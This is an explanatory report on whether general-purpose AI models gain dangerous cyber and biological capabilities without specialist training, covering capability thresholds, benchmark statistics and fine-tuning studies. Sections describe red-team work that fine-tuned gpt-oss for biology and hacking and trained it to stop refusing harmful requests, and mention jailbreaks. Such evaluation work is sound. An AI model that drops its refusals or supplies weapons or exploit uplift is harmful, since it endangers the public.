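# Whether General-Purpose AI Models Reach Specialist Dangerous Capabilities Without Specialist Training

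## General models, specialised models and danger thresholds

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, handle many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software, and companies release them for general use. Developers build specialised models mainly for one field, such as finding software flaws or designing proteins, either from scratch or by training a general model further. Some of these fields are hazardous. Attackers can use a newly found software flaw as readily as defenders can, and knowledge that helps people make medicines can also help them make weapons. A developer who wants a safer general model might therefore leave the hazardous subject out of its training, but this helps much less if the model picks up the skill anyway as it improves at other tasks.

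In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained for cyber tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the document of test results that accompanies the release, reports that Opus 5 was better at hacking than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but worse than Claude Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic offers only to vetted partners. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at spotting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) but was well behind at turning them into working exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Even if a developer continues to leave hacking practice out of training, one of its later models may hack as well as an older model that had the practice. In that case, leaving it out would only have delayed the capability.

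An early demonstration of a dangerous AI capability came from MegaSyn, a specialised system. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes it as software for finding medicines. In 2022 a team that normally used it for that purpose redirected it toward toxic molecules. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes this as a thought experiment that became "a computational proof". The system produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, according to the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, though nobody synthesised or tested any of them.

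MegaSyn was dangerous because its intended task, designing drugs, was so similar to designing toxic molecules. A general-purpose model is not built for a single task, so any dangerous capability it has must come from its broad training.

### How developers train a model

To train a model, developers first collect text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and filter out unwanted content. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers can also remove examples containing dangerous knowledge at this stage.

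The next stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of this material. It works through billions or trillions of examples, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a "base model", which has a broad store of information but is not yet a useful assistant.

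Developers shape a general model through post-training. One method is supervised fine-tuning, where they train the model further on a chosen set of examples; Bengio and colleagues mention a general model that learns from a large collection of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, where the model produces outputs and receives a reward for good ones. The reward can be based on human preferences or, for tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics or programming, on a program that checks the result.

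This last method, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, matters a lot for cybersecurity because a program can check whether an attempted break-in on a practice machine succeeded. A developer can create hacking exercises in bulk and let the model attempt them repeatedly. The method is harder to apply to biology because, although a program can mark an exam question, testing whether a laboratory procedure works requires a laboratory.

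### Three meanings of "without specialised training"

A model can learn about a hazardous field at any of these stages, so the claim that it acquired a skill "without specialised training" is ambiguous.

Calling a model "general" may mean only that its developer made no separate specialist version. OpenAI does make specialist versions. In August 2026 it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, which *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) calls "our latest cybersecurity-specific model". OpenAI also has a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The news list OpenAI's *Safety* includes a successor, GPT-6 Cyber, under 5 November 2026. But a general model's ordinary post-training may also have included plenty of hacking exercises, and the label doesn't show whether it did.

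Product names are a poor guide to which models are specialised. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block work in high-risk fields, and Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted for a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the same way. So where Mythos 5.2 outscores Fable 5.2, the difference comes from the safeguards rather than from training.

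A stronger meaning is that the developer used no tasks from the field in post-training. Anthropic uses this sense when it calls Opus 5 "not specifically trained for cyber tasks". It made a similar statement about a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, whose cyber skill "likely emerges from its general capabilities". In SecurityWeek's account, however, Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on *offensive* cyber tasks, which would leave room for defensive ones. No version of the claim excludes training on ordinary programming, and a model that has learned to track down bugs has learned part of what a hacker does.

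In its strongest sense, "without specialised training" means that the developer removed the field's material from the pretraining data, so the model never read about the subject. Anthropic does not claim this for Opus 5. It trained the model on public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It filtered this mixture but does not report removing cybersecurity material. Because the open web holds a great deal of such material, Opus 5 almost certainly read about hacking during training. On Anthropic's account, the claim that Opus 5 learned to hack without specialised training is still true if it means that the model had no specialised practice.

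A developer could also remove a subject from the pretraining data and then train the model on exercises in it, or release a single general model, with no specialist version, that had done years' worth of hacking exercises. Whether withholding training keeps a model safe depends heavily on whether the developer withheld the domain data, the practice or only a specialist version. If a skill appears without domain practice, general ability and reading were enough to produce it. If it appears without domain data, the model must have worked the subject out from related ones, and the developer would have very little left to withhold.

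Outsiders can seldom check any of this. Bengio and colleagues report that companies across the industry disclose limited and inconsistent information about training data, in part to protect trade secrets. Anthropic knows which exercises it left out, but it is inferring that the remaining skill "likely" comes from general progress. Testing this directly would require training the same model with and without the exercises and comparing the two.

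### Capability thresholds

Every model has some skill in chemistry and computing, so developers need a way to decide how much is dangerous. Most use capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will apply stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, compares these with the alternatives. A threshold based on computing power is the easiest to measure, but more computing power does not always bring more risk. A threshold based on risk captures what people care about, but nobody can estimate future risks reliably. Thresholds can also be based on harmful outcomes, but this requires realistic and complete scenarios. Capability thresholds are a compromise, and they are the most common choice for cyber risk.

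OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each field it tracks. Both concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at High could "amplify existing pathways" to such harm (OpenAI, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*), and a model at Critical could open unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one. It also commits to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

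Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In the table, a zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's makers don't know about, and a hardened target is a well-protected one.

| Developer | Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, biology and chemistry | Give people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
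| OpenAI | Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, when connected to equipment, carry out the whole making of a regulated or new biological threat with no human intervention |
| OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice |
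| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | With tools but no human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or plan and execute novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | Significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and to deploy, non-novel weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
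| Anthropic | CB-2 | Stand in for scarce human expertise, so that a well-resourced team could design and deploy a novel weapon without recruiting one of a few world-leading specialists |

OpenAI's High level in biology and Anthropic's CB-1 cover roughly the same case, a beginner with a known weapon, while OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's CB-2 both concern novel threats. But CB-1 includes deploying the weapon, whereas High covers only creating it, and Critical has a branch for full automation that CB-2 lacks. A finding under one company's policy therefore can't be assumed to hold under the other's. The definitions also use words like "meaningful" and "significantly", and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean.

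Both companies define the levels by what a model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. Specialised and general models therefore face the same thresholds and can receive the same rating. The Next Web reported that OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High in cybersecurity, below Critical. Both companies' Critical levels also count what a model does with tools, so a general model could reach one by operating a specialised tool well, even if it could never do the tool's work unaided.

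Any list of models at a danger threshold mixes models shown to have reached it with models that only might have. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published in August 2026, said the company "cannot rule out" the Critical level for a coming model, Astra, meaning that it could not show by tests that Astra was below the threshold. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, found that the model does meet the Critical definition. Anthropic likewise treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, and acknowledges that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold. It adds that the exact answer matters less once the matching safeguards are in place, so it may discuss the question in less detail.

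OpenAI's definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### A fixed level and a moving gap

General models can "catch up" with specialised ones in two senses. A later general model may reach the score that a specialised model had on a given date, or general models may narrow the gap with specialised models of the same period. Either can easily happen without the other.

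Let *G*₁ and *S*₁ be the scores of the general and specialised models of one generation, and *G*₂ and *S*₂ those of the next. The specialisation gain, *S*₁ − *G*₁, is the specialist's lead over the general model of its own generation. The generation gain, *G*₂ − *G*₁, is the general model's improvement from one generation to the next. The new general model matches or beats the old specialist (*G*₂ ≥ *S*₁) exactly when the generation gain is at least as large as the specialisation gain. The gap between general and specialised models of the same generation narrows only if the general model improves by more than the specialist does (*G*₂ − *G*₁ > *S*₂ − *S*₁). For example, if the general model goes from 40 to 55 while the specialist goes from 50 to 65, the new general model scores five points above the old specialist but still ten points below the new one.

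Three of Anthropic's models show the same pattern. When Mythos 5.1 came out it substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests that Anthropic reported. Opus 5.5 followed, then Mythos 5.2. On its product page for the last of these, Anthropic gives these scores, with the safeguards of Opus 5.5 switched off:

| Test | Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (cybersecurity) | 61.7% | 67.6% | 76.3% |
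| CVE Rediscovery (cybersecurity) | 78.3% | 81.3% | 89.6% |
| De novo binder design (protein design) | 79.1% | 82.6% | 85.1% |

In every row, Opus 5.5 scores higher than Mythos 5.1 but trails Mythos 5.2, by 8.7, 8.3 and 2.5 points. These are the company's own figures, and they don't settle whether general models reach specialist capabilities without specialist training. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with the general-release Fable 5.2, so the rows do not isolate the effect of specialised training. Scores also cannot exceed 100%, so once the leading model is near 90%, the gap will shrink if the others keep improving, whether or not the real difference in skill does.

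Danger thresholds depend on whether a general model reaches a fixed level of capability. A general model that can break into hardened systems unaided is just as dangerous even if a specialised model does it better. The changing gap between general and specialised models matters to anyone who hopes to keep defenders ahead by giving them stronger models first. OpenAI takes this approach through Daybreak, a programme that offers advanced cyber capabilities to approved defenders. Defenders would lose that head start if the gap closed.

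Even a fixed level can shift over time, depending on how the developer words it. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, a baseline that won't change. Amazon's cyber threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, requires uplift (how much better people do with the model than with other resources) beyond "other publicly available research or tools", which improve every year. What counts as "hardened" also changes, because defenders keep patching. A model whose skills stay the same could therefore meet Amazon's threshold one year and fall short of it two years later.

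## Why general training might produce specialist skills: theory and cross-model statistics

Anthropic attributed Claude Sonnet 5's hacking skill to the model's general capabilities. The usual reason to expect this is that hacking consists largely of abilities that developers already train for other purposes.

### The transfer argument

To exploit a flaw in a program, an attacker must read the code closely enough to notice where it might do something its author did not intend. The attacker then forms a hypothesis about what would trigger the flaw, tests it with software tools, and tries again when the hypothesis is wrong, as most are. A programmer tracking down a bug does much the same. So a model trained to be good at each of these steps should be fairly good at exploiting flaws, even if its training included no hacking exercises.

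General training rewards every part of a specialist skill. Pretraining data includes a lot of code and discussions of what went wrong with it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that much of the internet records the products of human thought, such as political arguments and mathematical reasoning, so a model that gets better at predicting the text also gets better at modelling those products. Prediction improves smoothly, following a power law, as developers increase parameters, data and computing power in the right proportions.

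Post-training teaches the remaining skills. When a developer rewards a model for making a broken program pass its tests, the model has to guess at the cause, run the program and read the error messages. Longer tasks also reward it for continuing after a failed attempt.

Small improvements on each step of a task can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the attack about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). If general training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the attack about 35% of the time. To someone who measures only completed attacks, this modest general improvement would look like a dangerous skill that had suddenly appeared.

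The same arithmetic can also limit transfer. Suppose nine steps of an attack each succeed 90% of the time, but the tenth succeeds only 5% of the time because it needs something that general training doesn't teach. The model then completes the attack about 2% of the time, and perfecting the other nine steps would raise this only to 5%. SecurityWeek reported that Claude Opus 5 lagged Claude Mythos 5 mainly in building working exploits, which would fit a bottleneck like this.

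### Where transfer may fail

A general model learns mostly from text, and some knowledge is found in other kinds of data. Papers and websites discuss genes, but the patterns that help in designing a protein appear across very large collections of genetic sequences, which make up little of ordinary text. Biological design tools are specialised models that learn from these sequences, so they have an advantage that better reading and reasoning wouldn't obviously remove. A developer could add the sequences to a general model's training, but that would be specialised training.

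Other knowledge was never written down. Experienced laboratory workers learn by watching and repeating, and may struggle to explain how they can tell that a cell culture is unhealthy. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a developer's risk assessment of a coding model, includes tests of both "formal and tacit" knowledge in biology, but a written question can only test tacit knowledge that someone has managed to put into words. The coding model scored at or below comparable open models on the chemical and biological tests, so the results show no sign that extra coding skill carries over to biology. This is weak evidence, because one of the comparison models was also a coding model.

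Some skills also need practice with feedback. A model that has read about exploits may not have learned what to do when one fails against software built to resist it. Ordinary programming exercises provide some of this practice, but probably not the hardest part.

General models mainly lack practice in cybersecurity, because code is text and much of it is public. In biology they also lack data, as well as techniques that have not been written down. General models should therefore catch up with specialised ones sooner in cybersecurity than in biology, though this prediction is based on the nature of the two fields and could be wrong.

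### When a general model passes a specialised one

As the earlier example with two generations showed, the next general model passes the last specialised one when the generation gain exceeds the specialisation gain. If *G*(*n*) and *S*(*n*) are the scores of the general and specialised models in any generation *n*, the condition is

*G*(*n*+1) − *G*(*n*) > *S*(*n*) − *G*(*n*).

If one generation's gain is smaller than the gain from specialised training, the general model may still catch up with today's specialised model a few releases later. Suppose each new general model gains *g* on the hazardous skill and specialised training always adds *s*. After *k* releases the general model has gained *kg*, so it passes today's specialised model once *k* > *s*/*g*. This happens eventually if *g* stays above zero, because today's specialised model doesn't improve. But where the skill depends on data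 the model never sees, *g* could stay near zero while scores on everything else rise.

Percentages are an awkward unit for these gains. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of the model's failures, while going from 94% to 99% removes five-sixths of them. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, capture this difference. A success rate of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 80% is 4 to 1. The log-odds of a success rate *p* is the logarithm of this ratio, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and it has no upper or lower limit.

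A simple theory of test scores leads to the same unit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Rearranging the formula gives log-odds = α(*C* − *D*), so an equal rise in capability adds an equal amount of log-odds anywhere on the curve. In percentages it adds a lot in the middle and very little near the ends.

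*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) tested units of this kind by hiding known scores and trying to predict them. Among the methods that could predict every missing score, those using log-odds were about the best, with a median error of 4.6 points. Some other ways of stretching the ends of the scale did almost exactly as well, so the result isn't specific to log-odds. Multiple-choice tests also need a correction, because a model that guesses among four options scores 25%. Kearns corrects for this by replacing *p*/(1 − *p*) with (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *p*), where *c* is the score from guessing.

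In the following invented example, each new generation multiplies the general model's odds by four, and specialised training always multiplies them by three.

| Generation | General model | Specialised model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 42.9% | 22.9 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 75.0% | 25.0 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 92.3% | 12.3 |
| 4 | 94.1% | 98.0% | 3.8 |

Every general model from the second generation on beats the previous generation's specialised model, because each generation multiplies the odds of success by four, while specialised training multiplies them by three. Within a generation, the gap in percentage points between the two models widens at first and then almost disappears, even though specialised training always triples the odds. In the fourth generation, the general model still fails nearly three times as often as the specialised one, 5.9% of the time against 2.0%. If each generation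 only doubled the general model's odds, it would take two releases to pass the first specialised model.

The gap between the general model and the current specialised model persists because the developer applies the specialised training to the newest general model, so whatever raises *G* also raises *S*. The gap closes only if specialised training adds less to stronger models, perhaps because they already know most of what the exercises teach, or if the developer stops producing specialised models.

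Converting scores to log-odds preserves their order, so the choice of unit does not affect whether one model has passed another. It does affect how fast the gap appears to be closing, as does the choice of benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a log-odds capability scale to study the price of AI services, then refitted it without six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The ranking of models hardly changed (correlation 0.998 between the two orderings), but the contribution of rising capability to the fall in prices, which depends on the distances between models, dropped to about half under two of three statistical treatments. A finding that a general model passed a specialist is therefore more reliable than an estimate of how many releases it took to close a given distance. Companies that release general and cyber versions of the same model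 provide real values for the specialisation gain, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests successive models, provides values for the generation gain.

### The general factor

In the overtaking model, each generation of AI models improves generally, and the hazardous skill improves along with the rest. If AI models improve this way, those that do well on one benchmark should do well on others. Psychologists found a similar pattern in people more than a century ago and attributed it to a general factor of intelligence.

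To find a general factor, researchers start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescale every column to the same average and spread, so that no benchmark counts for more just because its scores vary more. They then find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. If twelve benchmarks had nothing in common, this sum would capture little more than a twelfth of the total variation. A much larger share means that scores on the benchmarks rise and fall together.

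Factor analysis, a related method, is meant to separate what benchmarks share from what is specific to each. The researcher must also decide how many factors to keep. A common rule is to compare the real table with random tables of the same size and keep only the factors larger than chance would produce.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, applied this approach to 591 models and 12 tests. They started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies to avoid counting much the same evidence many times. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50% for people.

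Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower factors beneath the general one, covering reasoning, specialist knowledge, reading and mathematics. That model produced impossible negative variances, so they tried others and chose one with a general factor and a single factor for knowledge and reading. The 65.6% figure therefore comes from a structure they chose after seeing the data. They also acknowledge that their tests were fairly similar, which probably inflated the figure.

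The tests included computer security, but only in a group of questions that also covered marketing and general facts. Scores for this group correlated at 0.99 with scores for law, business ethics and philosophy. So on exam questions, models that scored higher in one subject scored higher in nearly all of them, though grouping security with other subjects would hide any pattern specific to it.

### Hazardous knowledge and general capability

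Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) worried that companies could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety, so in *Safetywashing* they checked which safety benchmarks simply track general capability. They also looked directly at hazardous knowledge.

They took twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as common sense, mathematics and medicine, and extracted the first principal component. It captured 70.8% of the variation among the 26 chat models they used. Each model's position on this component became its capability score:

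capability score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ,

where *B* is the rescaled table of scores and PC₁ is the list of weights. They then compared the order of the models on this score with their order on each safety benchmark. The resulting correlation is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

One of the benchmarks was WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Ren and colleagues wanted higher scores to mean greater safety, so they scored WMDP in reverse and reported negative correlations. With the signs reversed, hazardous knowledge correlated with general capability at 0.875 in biology, 0.811 in chemistry and 0.860 in cybersecurity. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks correlated at 0.675 on average. But the general capability score combines twelve tests, so it is less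 noisy than a single test and will tend to correlate more strongly with anything related to it.

This result was not inevitable, since resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) correlated only weakly with capability, between −0.28 and −0.43. But WMDP overlaps in content with the capability benchmarks, which included a medical exam and MMLU, a large set of exam questions that covers computer security and medical genetics. Part of WMDP's correlation with capability may reflect similar questions in a similar format.

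The models are also old. The stronger ones included Llama-3 70B, and the weakest that Ren and colleagues list had half a billion parameters. Such a wide range makes high correlations more likely, because almost any test will separate a tiny model from a large one.

Biology scores on WMDP correlated with general capability as strongly as cybersecurity scores did. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction that transfer is harder in biology, because WMDP tests written knowledge, which models learn best from general training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which used the chemistry part to assess a newer model, warns that a higher score does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability to misuse chemicals. The correlation is therefore good evidence that general models learn hazardous facts as they improve, but much weaker evidence that they learn to carry out an attack.

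### One dimension or several

Studies of newer models have also found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. It is less settled whether anything important remains once that factor is removed.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two numbers per model could reproduce most of a public table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks. The first tracks general capability, and scores on every benchmark rise with it. The second separates domains, with long-context and coding tests on one side and competition mathematics and web-search tasks on the other. CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, falls on the side with mathematics and search, which is slightly surprising if hacking skill develops mainly from ordinary programming. Its position may reflect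 when developers reported the scores, since over three-quarters of the table is empty, several benchmarks on CyberGym's side date from 2026, and the models furthest towards the coding side are older.

Specialisation could still matter, because the median error in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's predictions is about as large as the gaps between Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on Anthropic's tests. A general factor can explain most of the difference between a tiny model and a frontier model and still fail to predict a specialist's lead over its closest rival.

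In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) ran two tests on the same data and got opposing results. Zhu set the hypotheses in advance and used 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were "economic", meaning they imitate paid professional work or tasks that use tools. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation the benchmarks shared, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

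Zhu then hid each economic benchmark in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. The average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The three factors did better by a small but statistically clear margin with the linear methods that fitted best, but did worse with methods based on decision trees. So a single general score can miss part of what a benchmark measures even if that benchmark doesn't form its own factor, and this could also be true of a cyber benchmark.

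The results also depend on the units used for the scores. Kearns analysed 19 reasoning tasks and found that one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When he converted the scores to log-odds, that factor split into two of similar size, with 41% and 37%, and a smaller third. When Zhu made the same conversion, the first factor grew to 91.8%. Kearns used closely related tasks from one collection, while Zhu used separate benchmarks of frontier models. Different rules for deciding how many factors to keep add to the disagreement. Zhu cites one earlier study that found three factors and another that found eight. Because the number of factors depends partly on the researcher's choices, it can't settle whether hacking is a separate skill.

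Comparing benchmark scores across models cannot reveal a capability that the benchmarks don't test, or one on which the models barely differ, a point that *The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) makes mathematically. Unwritten laboratory skill is an obvious candidate, since few benchmarks involve physical work.

### Correlation and cause

Even a perfect correlation between general capability and hacking skill would not show that the first causes the second. Suppose models learned to hack only from hacking exercises, and companies that trained larger models also gave them more exercises. The larger models would score higher on both general and hacking tests, just as they would if general capability produced the hacking skill. But if a company trained a model without the exercises, it would be unable to hack if the skill came only from them, and still able to if the skill came from general capability.

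Release date creates a similar problem. Newer models have more recent data, better training methods and more post-training of every kind, so almost any two abilities will rise together over time. In Zhu's table, release date accounts for about half the variation in the dominant factor (*R*² = 0.505). When he removed the part of each score that release date could predict, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The uncertainty range for that change runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall, so he could not rule out that there was no drop.

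Kearns made a comparable adjustment for model size, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Much of the correlation therefore remains after controlling for size, which makes it less likely that size alone explains all of it, but neither adjustment isolates a cause. Reasoning also improves in newer and larger models, so controlling for date or size removes some of the effect that the transfer argument predicts. Zhu makes the same point about date, noting that the part he removed contains real progress.

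The amount of computing power used in training doesn't separate the explanations either. Ren and colleagues found that it correlated with hazardous biology knowledge at 0.911, even more closely than their capability score did. When no figure had been published, they estimated it as six times the number of parameters times the amount of training text. More text usually includes more text about biology, so a model trained with more computing power may answer more questions about hazardous biology correctly because it reasons better or because its training text contained more of the relevant facts.

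The statistics lack data on how much training each model received in each field. Companies seldom publish this, so researchers look for signs of it in the scores. Ho and colleagues compared each model's actual scores with those its general capability predicted. Claude models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimise for different things. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also cite research relating their second number to how much a model practised the kind of task in a benchmark. If specialised practice affects scores on coding and images, it probably affects hacking too.

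The choice of models can also change the result. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), which studied safe behaviour rather than dangerous skill, found a correlation of −0.45 between capability and a safety measure across 21 models. With newer models added, for a total of 40, the correlation was −0.16, though the uncertainty range still included −0.45. A correlation found in 2024 models may not hold for 2026 models, particularly if developers have changed what they train for.

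Someone can extrapolate the correlation to predict whether next year's models will have more hazardous knowledge without knowing its cause, provided that companies keep training models in roughly the same way. But a developer that wants to make a model safer by leaving out hacking exercises cannot extrapolate from it, because leaving them out would change the practice that may have produced the correlation.

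## Experiments that add specialised training to a model

Researchers can directly measure the gain from specialised training by testing a model before and after training it further in one field. If they also test a stronger general model, they can see whether specialised training or general improvement raises performance in that field more.

The simplest example comes from competitive programming, a harmless field in which contestants solve puzzles by writing code that is marked automatically. OpenAI took o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, and trained it further on hard programming problems. It also built a procedure to generate thousands of candidate solutions, group those that behaved alike and choose up to 50 to submit. OpenAI entered the resulting system, o1-ioi, in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a leading programming contest.

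OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports ratings for each step on Codeforces, a programming contest website. The extra training raised o1's rating from 1673 to 1807, and the selection procedure raised it to 2214. An early version of o3, OpenAI's next general model, reached 2724 without the procedure. Specialisation therefore added 541 points to o1's rating, mostly through the selection procedure, while o3 rated 1,051 points above the original o1. On the IOI problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 scored 396, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

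But OpenAI had given o3 even more reinforcement learning than o1, and this method suits programming. Without training in programming, the general model might not have overtaken the specialised one. Other researchers still found hand-built procedures useful. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used one to bring a general model, gpt-oss-120b, to gold-medal level on the 2025 problems.

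### Training gpt-oss for biology and hacking

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and train it further. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can no longer add safeguards or withdraw the model, as it could if it hosted the model itself. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release.

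OpenAI researchers considered an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model comparable to gpt-oss from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning methods, they trained one version of gpt-oss for biology and another for cybersecurity, and released neither. They compared both with o3, a stronger general model that had received no extra training for the study.

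Wallace and colleagues trained the biology version to search the web and answer questions from public and in-house datasets. They also trained it to find mistakes in laboratory instructions, because early versions had trailed experts most on that task. Finally, they trained it to stop refusing harmful requests, so that a low score would reflect a lack of ability.

They then gave it four written tests: one on planning, one on practical knowledge that is hard to find in print, and two on working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. The biology version beat o3 by one point on the practical-knowledge test and did worse on the other three. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers the finished model instead of a near-final one, reports a higher score for o3 on the practical-knowledge test too. SecureBio, a non-profit that ran four further tests, found that the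 two models scored about the same on average, but judged o3 better in overall reliability and depth.

Both models still fell short of human experts at finding faults in laboratory work. For one test, PhD scientists wrote questions about procedures that they had carried out themselves and that nobody could look up online. No model reached 36.4%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

The extra training substantially raised some of the biology scores. However, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to web browsing and to the model no longer refusing requests, so the training seems to have taught it less specialist biology than one might infer from the higher scores.

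The specialised model also lost most of its lead over other open-weight models while the study was under way. SecureBio had found it 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight rival. Two newer general models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, then came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the specially trained gpt-oss on its biology tests, even though it had given them no extra training and no web browser. Gpt-oss kept a clear lead only on the test that the PhD scientists wrote, and it already had that lead before the extra training.

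For cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver exploits a weakness to recover a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and counted a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. The training raised the score by less than the margin of error, and according to the model card, the trained version scored 3 points below o3. The researchers also used five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack, and no model completed any of them unaided.

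Other ways of drawing out more ability did little better. The researchers trained the model to imitate successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and separately had it choose the best of several possible next moves, but no method added more than four points. They estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker working privately could feasibly make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system would risk detection.

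In this experiment, gpt-oss mostly failed for reasons that had little to do with security: it wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, made poor use of hints and gave up too early on promising approaches. In the ten-step attack described earlier, these are weak steps that more knowledge of hacking would not fix. A model with better general skills would get past them, so o3 could beat gpt-oss even though only gpt-oss had received extra practice at hacking.

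There are three main objections to drawing a wider conclusion from this. First, 264 exercises is little training. Second, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their exercises covered cryptography well but included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they tested the model with fairly basic tools. Third, in biology, they did not restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. A larger effort might have produced a larger gain.

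Another objection is that o3 may itself have had specialised training. The study does not report how much hacking or biology o3's original training included, so "general" here means only that nobody made a specialist version of o3 for the comparison.

The third is that specialised training might help a strong model more than a weak one. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so a model that rarely succeeds because it gives up early on hard exercises has little to learn from. A stronger model would solve more of them and could learn more. The small gain for gpt-oss therefore doesn't show that the gain would be small for a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has since made a cyber version from the same generation as Sol.

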